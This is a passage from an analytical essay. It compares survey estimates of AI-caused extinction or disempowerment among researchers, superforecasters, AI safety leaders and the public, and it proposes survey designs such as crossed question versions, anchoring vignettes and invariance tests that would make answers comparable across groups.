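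Because of that last difference, the wording effect could be larger than it appears. If the XPT's experts were more worried than machine learning researchers in general, the researchers would have answered the XPT's question with less than 3%. The increase from that answer to their 5% would then be more than a factor of 1.7, and wording would leave less of the gap unexplained.

#### Testing the substitution

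The XPT's experts were probably more worried. Many had contact with effective altruism, and all had chosen to spend months on a tournament about existential risk. Grace and colleagues found medians of 9% among ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI's social impact and 5% among those who had thought about it little. If the XPT's experts resemble the first group, multiplying their 3% by 5/9 to adjust for this difference gives about 1.7%.

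LEAP allows another check. Its experts gave 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, while the XPT's AI experts gave 12% on almost the same question. Multiplying the 3% for extinction by 5/12 gives 1.25%.

Another approach multiplies the researchers' 5% by the share of it that might be literal extinction. The table compares the results.

| Basis for the researchers' answer to the XPT question | Answer | Ratio to superforecasters | Share of gap that remains |
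|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers ignore the change in wording | 5% | 13 | 100% |
| XPT's AI experts | 3% | 8 | 80% |
| XPT's AI experts, adjusted for familiarity with the subject | 1.7% | 4.4 | 57% |
| XPT's AI experts, adjusted by LEAP | 1.25% | 3.3 | 46% |
| ESPAI's 5%, if a quarter is extinction | 1.25% | 3.3 | 46% |
| ESPAI's 5%, if a tenth is extinction | 0.5% | 1.3 | 11% |

The top row is more plausible than it looks, because ESPAI's median did not change when the question included a 100-year deadline. The bottom row is also possible, since AI Impacts suspects that literal extinction makes up only a small part of its respondents' figures.

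The original 80% amounts to assuming that 60% of the researchers' 5% is for extinction by 2100. That share is well above Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of AI takeovers would end in extinction, so 80% is probably too high. The two calculations that give 1.25% use different data, but each depends on one rough ratio, so their exact agreement is partly luck. A reasonable reading of the table is that between half and four-fifths of the gap remains. That range leaves out sampling error, which is large because the XPT figure comes from only 29 AI experts.

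#### Changing the superforecasters' question instead

Reversing the calculation gives an estimate of how superforecasters would answer ESPAI's question. Their 0.38% extinction estimate becomes 1.5% if extinction makes up a quarter of the combined outcome, and 7.6% if it makes up a twentieth. The researchers' 5% is about 3.3 times the first figure but lower than the second.

Removing the deadline would probably raise their answer further. In the questionnaire, extending the deadline by a century tripled their median for extinction. Tripling 0.38% gives 1.1%, before adding any probability of disempowerment. Nobody has asked superforecasters the ESPAI question, and the order of the two groups might reverse if someone did.

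This makes the direction of the gap less certain than the XPT alone suggests, because none of the tournament's AI risk questions counted a loss of control in which no one died.

### AI safety leaders and machine learning researchers

The median in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* was 25%, five times the researchers' 5%. Both questions combined extinction with disempowerment, so this comparison avoids the largest difficulty in the previous one. Some of the remaining differences would tend to widen the gap, and others would tend to narrow it.

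| Difference | Safety leaders | Machine learning researchers | Effect on the apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Any | AI | Makes it too large |
| Disempowerment | Any permanent loss of control | Only if about as severe as extinction | Makes it too large |
| Time horizon | Before 2100 | None | Makes it too small |
| Survey date | February 2026 | October 2023 | Unknown |

Asking about catastrophe from any cause, rather than only from AI, probably raises estimates modestly. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert, assuming rapid AI progress, gave 15% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 10% for one caused by AI, a factor of 1.5. Safety leaders probably attribute at least as large a share of their total estimate to AI, so the factor for them would be 1.5 or less.

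The deadline probably matters even less. Most of the leaders expect AGI by the mid-2030s, which leaves more than 60 years before 2100 for something to go wrong. The XPT's AI experts raised their median estimate by a factor of only 1.2 when the questionnaire extended the deadline by a century.

The medians for ESPAI's versions of the extinction question differed by a factor of 2, which is a rough guide to the effect of disempowerment's broader meaning. This allowance is generous, because the means differed by much less.

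If the differences in wording about cause and disempowerment widen the gap by factors of 1.5 and 2, and the difference in deadlines narrows it by a factor of 1.2, the gap under identical wording is 5 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 2 × 1.2 = 2. If only the deadline matters, the gap is 5 × 1.2 = 6. So the safety leaders' estimate would probably still be two to six times as high as the other group's if both answered the same question.

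The survey dates could change this result. If researchers have become more worried since 2023, their median may have moved from 5% to 10%, the next highest common answer. That would halve the gap. Their answers hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, but that is weak evidence about the following two and a half years.

The individual answers also point to a real difference between the groups. The lowest answer among the 59 safety leaders was 5%, the same as the researchers' median, and three-quarters of the leaders answered 14% or more. In ESPAI, fewer than half of the researchers answered 10% or more. A small adjustment for wording could not make the two sets of answers similar.

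Familiarity with the subject may account for part of this difference. The leaders' median is only 2.8 times the 9% from researchers who had thought a lot about the issue, so comparing the leaders with that subgroup shrinks the gap by a little over a third on the logarithmic scale.

### AI safety leaders and superforecasters

The gap between 25% and 0.38% is a factor of 66, the largest between any two of these groups' headline medians. One adjustment needs no guesswork, because the leaders' question covered every cause and the XPT's superforecasters also estimated extinction by 2100 from every cause, with a median of 1%. Using 1% instead of 0.38% reduces the gap to a factor of 25, which removes 23% of it on a logarithmic scale.

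The outcomes still differ, because the leaders' 25% includes disempowerment as well as extinction. If extinction makes up a quarter of that 25%, the leaders' figure falls to about 6%, and the gap to a factor of about 6. If extinction's share is a tenth, the gap is a factor of 2.5, and if it is nine-tenths, 22.5. Wording could therefore explain anything from about a quarter to more than three-quarters of the original gap.

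Estimating the superforecasters' answer to the leaders' question gives a narrower range. With shares of 25% and 5%, their figure for extinction or disempowerment caused by AI is between 1.5% and 7.6%. Adding about 0.6% for extinction from other causes gives roughly 2% to 8%, and the leaders' 25% is then between 12 and 3 times as high. (Adding medians is only approximate.)

The leaders are still more worried than the superforecasters under all these assumptions. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the three and a half years between the surveys. The evidence therefore does not support quoting the factor of 66 as a measure of how much the two groups disagree.

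### The public and everyone else

Wording changes the public's estimates by more than any two groups differ. A change of format lowered college graduates' median from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of about 600,000. Safety leaders and superforecasters differ by a factor of 66.

Polls in percentages also disagree with one another. Rethink Priorities found a median of about 15% among American adults for extinction from AI by 2100. Ranking the public among the other groups by their headline medians gives a different result for each figure:

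| Public's figure | Groups above the public | Groups below the public |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Safety leaders | Machine learning researchers, XPT AI experts, superforecasters |
| 2% | Safety leaders, machine learning researchers, XPT AI experts | Superforecasters |
| 1 in 30 million | All four | None |

The safety leaders may not even have the highest estimate for extinction. Their 25% includes disempowerment, while the public's 15% is for extinction alone. If extinction accounts for a quarter of the leaders' figure, their extinction estimate is about 6%, less than half the public's.

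The last row of the table is not a fair comparison, because the public answered in odds and the other groups answered in percentages. When the public answered the XPT's questions in percentages, their median for extinction from AI was between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts for all three dates. This is the best available evidence of the public's rank, but that rank may hold only when everyone answers in percentages. For the public to stay above the superforecasters if both groups answered in odds, the superforecasters' estimate would have to fall by a factor of more than 114,000. A drop that large seems unlikely among people who already use very small percentages.

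Whether the public gives higher estimates than superforecasters also depends on the event. In the XPT, the public gave a higher median for extinction, but in LEAP they gave half the superforecasters' figure for a much smaller AI disaster. Both groups answered in percentages each time. It therefore makes little sense to say the public is more or less worried than forecasters without naming the event.

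Views also differ within the public. Kestin and Soares compared three groups' agreement with the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and 93% of the audience at a Harvard talk, surveyed before it began. The surveys took place at different times, but the wording cannot explain these differences.

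### Published attempts to explain the gaps

Published discussions of these surveys usually list possible reasons for a gap without measuring their effects. Kestin and Soares, for example, name five likely causes of the tenfold difference between their audience's estimates and those of ESPAI's researchers, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

A surplus of well-informed attendees does not explain the high median, because before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to those of people who knew little. The audience agreed unusually strongly with the priority statement, which suggests that self-selection mattered, but we cannot calculate from that agreement how much self-selection changed the probability estimates.

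In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, the 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, a reader tried to explain why its estimates were higher than those from a conference on global catastrophic risks. The reader suggested a combination of chance, publicity that favoured lower estimates in some surveys, and the influence of knowing who had sent the questions. The conference survey also asked only about extinction by 2100 from "superintelligent AI", and the reader wondered whether attendees thought this made up less than 25% of all existential risk from AI.

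If so, the narrower outcome alone would explain a factor of more than 4. Greenblatt's estimate for takeovers implies a similar factor, but the reader was guessing and the two figures cover different sets of outcomes.

Rosenberg and colleagues went furthest in measuring the reasons for a gap, but they studied disagreement about AI itself. Their concerned and sceptical forecasters answered the same questions, so wording could contribute to the gap only if the groups interpreted it differently. The researchers looked for near-term events whose outcomes would narrow the gap, which was roughly 20 percentage points. The most useful one would, in expectation, close only about 5% of it.

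This result also depends on the scale. Five percent of 20 points is one point, and if the concerned group's estimate fell by that much, from 20% to 19%, the ratio between the groups would hardly change. If the sceptics' estimate instead rose from 0.12% to 1.12%, the ratio would fall from 167 to 18, closing 44% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the total variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty, so much of the spread would remain even if the experts' central estimates matched. The experts answered identically worded questions, and the split covers all the panel's questions, not just those about catastrophe.

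*Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares ways of averaging the XPT's answers. Depending on the type of risk, the highest average was between 12 and 179 times the lowest, but individual forecasters differed by far more. Neither analysis separates the effect of wording from the effect of group. Doing so would require a split-sample experiment in both groups.

### The comparisons side by side

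The table gives each gap as a ratio. The wording factor is the part of the gap that wording, including the response format, could explain. Multiplying it by the corresponding part that wording cannot explain gives the raw gap, apart from rounding. A wording factor below 1 means the difference in wording hides part of the gap. The ranges reflect the assumptions above and leave out sampling error.

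| Groups, higher median first | Raw gap | Part wording could explain | Part wording cannot explain | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts and superforecasters | 8 | None, apart from different readings of the same question | About 8 | High for the direction, moderate for the size |
| Machine learning researchers and superforecasters | 13 | Probably 1.7 to 4, possibly all of it | Probably 3 to 8 | Moderate for the direction, low for the size |
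| Safety leaders and machine learning researchers | 5 | 0.9 to 2.5 | 2 to 6 | High for the direction, moderate for the size |
| Safety leaders and superforecasters | 66 | 3 to 26 | 2.5 to 22.5 | High for the direction, low for the size |
| Public and superforecasters | 5, using the public's 2% | All of it, if the public's answers in odds are closer to their views | None established | Low for the direction and the size |
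| Machine learning researchers and public | 2.5, using the public's 2% | All of it, since the public's 15% reverses the order | None established | Low for the direction and the size |
| Safety leaders and public | 12.5, using the public's 2% | All of it, if most of the leaders' figure is disempowerment | None established | Low for the direction and the size |

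## Writing questions whose answers can be compared across groups

Estimates of how much of the gap between two groups comes from question wording have wide ranges, mainly because nobody has asked both groups the same pair of questions. A single survey could do this by randomly assigning the same question versions within every group. ESPAI randomly assigned versions only among machine learning researchers, so it could not compare them with superforecasters or the public.

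### A crossed design

In the simplest case, two groups each receive two versions of a question. The medians below are invented.

| Group | Extinction | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 2% |

The researchers' 5% for the broader outcome is 12.5 times the superforecasters' 0.4% for extinction. Comparing the answers within each row shows the effect of wording, which is a factor of 2.5 among researchers and 5 among superforecasters. The groups differ by a factor of 5 on extinction and 2.5 on the broader outcome, as each column shows. Adjusting for wording and then group, or in the reverse order, accounts for the full factor of 12.5 without anyone having to guess a missing answer.

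The same approach works for several features of a question at once:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Time horizon | By the end of 2050 | By the end of 2100 |
| Condition | None | Human-level AI exists by 2040 |
| Response format | Percentage | "1 in X" |

Crossing the four features gives 16 versions, and every respondent counts towards all four comparisons. With 1,600 researchers, 100 people see each version, so 800 answer about extinction alone and 800 about the broader outcome, with the other features balanced between the two halves. Changing one feature at a time would require a baseline and four variants with 320 people each, so each comparison would use 640 people instead of 1,600.

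Crossing question features, such as answer format and outcome, shows whether one changes the effect of another. For instance, switching to odds might lower answers about extinction far more than answers about disempowerment. Versions that test format should differ only in format. The Forecasting Research Institute's odds test also added a list of examples.

### How many respondents it takes

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect and on how widely answers vary. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is a difference of log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each side of a comparison needs about

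n = 15.7 × (s ÷ d)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the answers.

Earlier surveys suggest two values for *s*. The middle half of ESPAI's answers to the general version spanned 19 percentage points. Quartiles of 1% and 20% would fit that range and give an *s* of about 0.96. The middle 90% of the XPT's nonzero answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, which implies an *s* of about 1.7. Both estimates assume that the logarithms of the answers roughly follow a bell curve.

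| Spread of answers | People per side to detect a doubling | To detect a fivefold difference | To detect a tenfold difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in ESPAI | 160 | 30 | 15 |
| As in the XPT | 500 | 93 | 45 |

These figures are for comparing the average logarithms of answers. Comparing medians directly takes about 1.6 times as many people, and more still if answers bunch at round numbers. To show that a change of wording doubles one group's answers but leaves the other's unchanged, a survey also needs twice as many people for each wording in both groups.

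A survey of researchers or the public can recruit that many people, but superforecasters are scarce. If the answers of LEAP's 60 superforecasters were as spread out as those in the XPT, giving each half a different wording would reliably detect an effect only if the wording changed answers by a factor of about 17 or more. Dividing the 60 among sixteen versions would leave fewer than four people per version. Even if all 60 answered the same version, comparing them with a very large group of researchers would reliably detect only a difference of about fourfold or more.

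One solution is for each superforecaster to answer two versions of the question. People who give a high answer to one will usually give a high answer to the other, so comparing each person's two answers removes much of the variation between people. About 50 superforecasters would be enough to detect a doubling if the logarithms of the two answers had a correlation of 0.9, and about 250 if the correlation were 0.5. But people who see both versions may adjust one answer to fit the other, which hides the effect the wording would have had on its own.

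### Choosing the outcome, dates and scale

For nested outcomes, a survey can get the benefits of both methods by asking everyone about extinction and about "extinction or disempowerment" on separate screens, in random order. The answers on the first screen form a split-sample experiment because nobody has seen the other question yet. Each person's pair of answers gives the share of the broader outcome that they attribute to extinction, which is missing from the ESPAI and safety leaders' results.

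Deadlines should be calendar dates, such as "by the end of 2100", because "within 100 years" ends in a different year each time the survey runs. Using 2050 and 2100 would also match the XPT and LEAP. Once people have answered for their assigned date, the survey can ask about the other one and show both answers together, so that anyone who gave a lower probability for the later date can correct it.

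Respondents who are asked to assume a condition, such as human-level AI by 2040, should also say how likely they think it is. Analysts can then combine each person's probabilities instead of multiplying group medians.

The answer box should accept numbers well below 1%. After recording the first answer, the survey can show it in both forms, such as "0.01%, or 1 in 10,000", and let the person revise it. Showing both forms earlier would spoil the comparison between percentages and odds. Anyone who enters zero should be asked whether they mean impossible or very unlikely, because the two answers affect a geometric mean very differently.

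A new survey should also repeat one old question exactly, in the same position. ESPAI's general version is a good choice because results already exist for 2022 and 2023. Suppose the new survey finds a median of 8% on this question and 2% on a new one about extinction alone. Since the wording is the same, the rise from 5% in 2023 to 8% would suggest a change in opinion or in who responded. The ratio between the two medians would also give a rough way to convert earlier results. It would turn the 5% from 2023 into about 1.25% for extinction alone, assuming the ratio has not changed since.

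### Anchoring vignettes

People use phrases such as "somewhat likely" to mean different probabilities. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced anchoring vignettes to measure such differences. Respondents rate these short descriptions of imaginary cases on the same scale they use for their own answer. Because everyone rates the same cases, systematic differences in the ratings show differences in how people use the scale.

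In one test, 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. They also rated five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. The five ranged from Alison, who supported an opposition candidate who had promised to fix the problem and was about to win, to Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence.

The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, even though Mexico had recently voted out its ruling party and China had no comparable elections. The order reversed when King and colleagues compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the five cases. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses.

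Pollsters asking about extinction could also describe a town whose river has flooded in 10 of the past 100 years, and ask how likely a flood is next year. If a respondent calls both the flood and extinction from AI "somewhat likely", they may put extinction at very roughly 10%. If they call the flood "not very likely" but extinction "somewhat likely", they probably have a higher figure in mind. Asking about several towns with different flood records would narrow the range of figures they might mean.

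The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale the same way for the imaginary cases as for the main question. It would fail if people called a 5% chance of extinction "likely" because the outcome is so terrible, but did not call a 5% chance of a flood "likely". Vignette equivalence means that everyone understands the cases the same way. It would fail if superforecasters judged the chance of a flood from past records while other people allowed for climate change.

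Satisfying both assumptions is difficult. According to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, more detail helps people picture the same case but can make it harder to identify with the person described, so they may rate that person by a different standard. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested the assumptions among older people in eight African and Asian countries. Both failed in comparisons between countries, although vignette equivalence held within some countries. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* describes mixed results for written vignettes generally and says they make a survey longer and harder to answer.

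King and colleagues recommend asking the main question before the vignettes. In a survey about extinction, this order would also keep the flood figures from anchoring respondents' answers. Researchers can save time by having only a random part of the sample rate the vignettes, because a statistical model can apply the correction to everyone else.

The correction might be small. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) found that differences in how people use subjective scales are mostly individual and have little connection to socio-demographic traits. Such differences add noise within each group but largely cancel out in comparisons of large groups. Superforecasters and the public could still differ systematically in how they use scales, because their experience with probabilities differs much more than that of, say, younger and older voters.

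### Testing whether a question measures the same thing

Survey methodologists also test for measurement invariance, which holds when people with the same underlying opinion tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (Meredith, 1993) is a standard source for the theory. Wu, Li and Zumbo warn against assuming without evidence that answers are comparable between countries, between genders, or between the same people at different times.

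The usual test needs several questions about one underlying opinion, such as worry about AI. It models each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × worry + error

The intercept is the expected answer at a fixed reference level of worry, and the loading is how strongly the answer rises with worry. Analysts then check three conditions in order:

- **Configural invariance:** the same questions belong together in every group.
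- **Metric invariance:** each question has the same loading in every group.
- **Scalar invariance:** each question also has the same intercept in every group.

Comparing average levels of worry requires configural, metric and scalar invariance. Scalar invariance would fail if superforecasters and members of the public were equally worried but superforecasters wrote 1% and the public wrote 15%. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that the groups' total scores are not comparable at all if configural invariance fails.

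Questions about AI risk might well fail the configural test. The concerned and sceptical forecasters in the 2023 study had different harms in mind, so "worry about AI" may be one opinion in some groups and several in others. If so, comparing the groups question by question would be better than combining the answers into a score. Researchers can't run the test on a single extinction question, and 60 superforecasters are too few for a reliable result.

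### The LEAP scenario question

Neither method can fix a result if analysts report the answers as though people had been asked a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2025 with LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, when it reported predicted shares of the panel as probabilities. On average, experts had predicted that at the end of 2030, 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best match for what had happened and 28% would choose "slow".

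Suppose a panellist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the panellist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and otherwise 10%. Three different answers then seem reasonable:

- The probability of rapid progress is 20%.
- The average expected share of the panel is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.
- The most likely share is 10%.

The Institute scored the answers by squared error, which makes 26% the best response. Few people would work that out during a survey, especially after reading more than three pages of scenario descriptions. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading the question.

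A candidate's predicted share of votes can be very different from their predicted probability of winning. In the 2016 US presidential election, forecasts that gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning were based on projections that she would get 56% to 60% of electoral college votes, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*.

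The Institute made this choice because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while the panel's vote will give a definite result for scoring the forecasts. The Institute later corrected its description of the result, but this did not fix the data, because nobody knows how many people answered the question as written.

One critic proposed asking separately for the probability of each scenario, the chance that it will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panellists who will agree if it happens. The first answer would show what respondents believe, and the others would still allow scoring. A survey could also test the wording by asking a few people from each group to explain what their number means. Such a test might have exposed the problem before the whole panel answered.

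### The survey on AI subjective experience

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked both 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Respondents could see the definition again by moving the cursor over the term. A survey about disempowerment could display its definition in the same way, since the safety leaders interpreted that word in very different ways.

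Within each group, some respondents gave the probability that such a system would exist by 2024, 2034 and 2100. The others gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Question | AI researchers, median | Public, median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Probability by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Probability by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year of 10% probability | 2030 | 2030 |
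| Year of 50% probability | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year of 90% probability | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the researchers' and the public's 50% dates, but this doesn't prove that the two groups hold the same views. For 2100, the mean probability was 61.1% among researchers and 57.6% among the public. Given the sample sizes, the true mean for researchers could plausibly be anywhere from 2 points lower to 9 points higher than the public's.

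To compare the two framings, Dreksler and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers. For both groups together, the median curves agreed in the middle but not at the ends:

| Year | Asked for probabilities | Asked for years |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| 2080 | 65.5% | 86.7% |

Extinction estimates are mostly low probabilities, where the two framings differ by a factor of about 80. Part of this gap comes from the curve fitting, because respondents who were asked for years gave no date for any probability below 10%. A survey about extinction should therefore ask for small probabilities directly.

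The framing that asked for years also had no "never" option. In a separate question, the public's median chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 25%. Anyone who gives 25% or more cannot consistently name a year when the chance that AI has subjective experience reaches 90%, yet the public's median answer for that year was 2075. A question about the year of human extinction would need a "never" option even more.

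The low response rate is another weakness, since only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. But the invitation described the survey only as being about AI, which limits self-selection in the same way as ESPAI's neutral invitation does.

### A checklist for comparisons

Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Comparative Research*, propose a broad quality framework for surveys that compare groups. For extinction estimates, a shorter list covers the main points:

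- Quote both questions in full, with the outcome, cause, deadline, conditions and response format.
- State whether each figure is a probability, a share of people or a prediction of how others will answer.
- Use the same average for both groups, and give the gap as a ratio and in percentage points.
- Give the survey dates, response rates and selection methods, and the number of people who answered that version.
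- Look for a survey in which both groups answered identical wording. If there is none, say what evidence stands in for it.
- For any adjustment, say whose answer it changes, and give a range.
- Before treating "no significant difference" as agreement, check how large a gap the survey could have missed.
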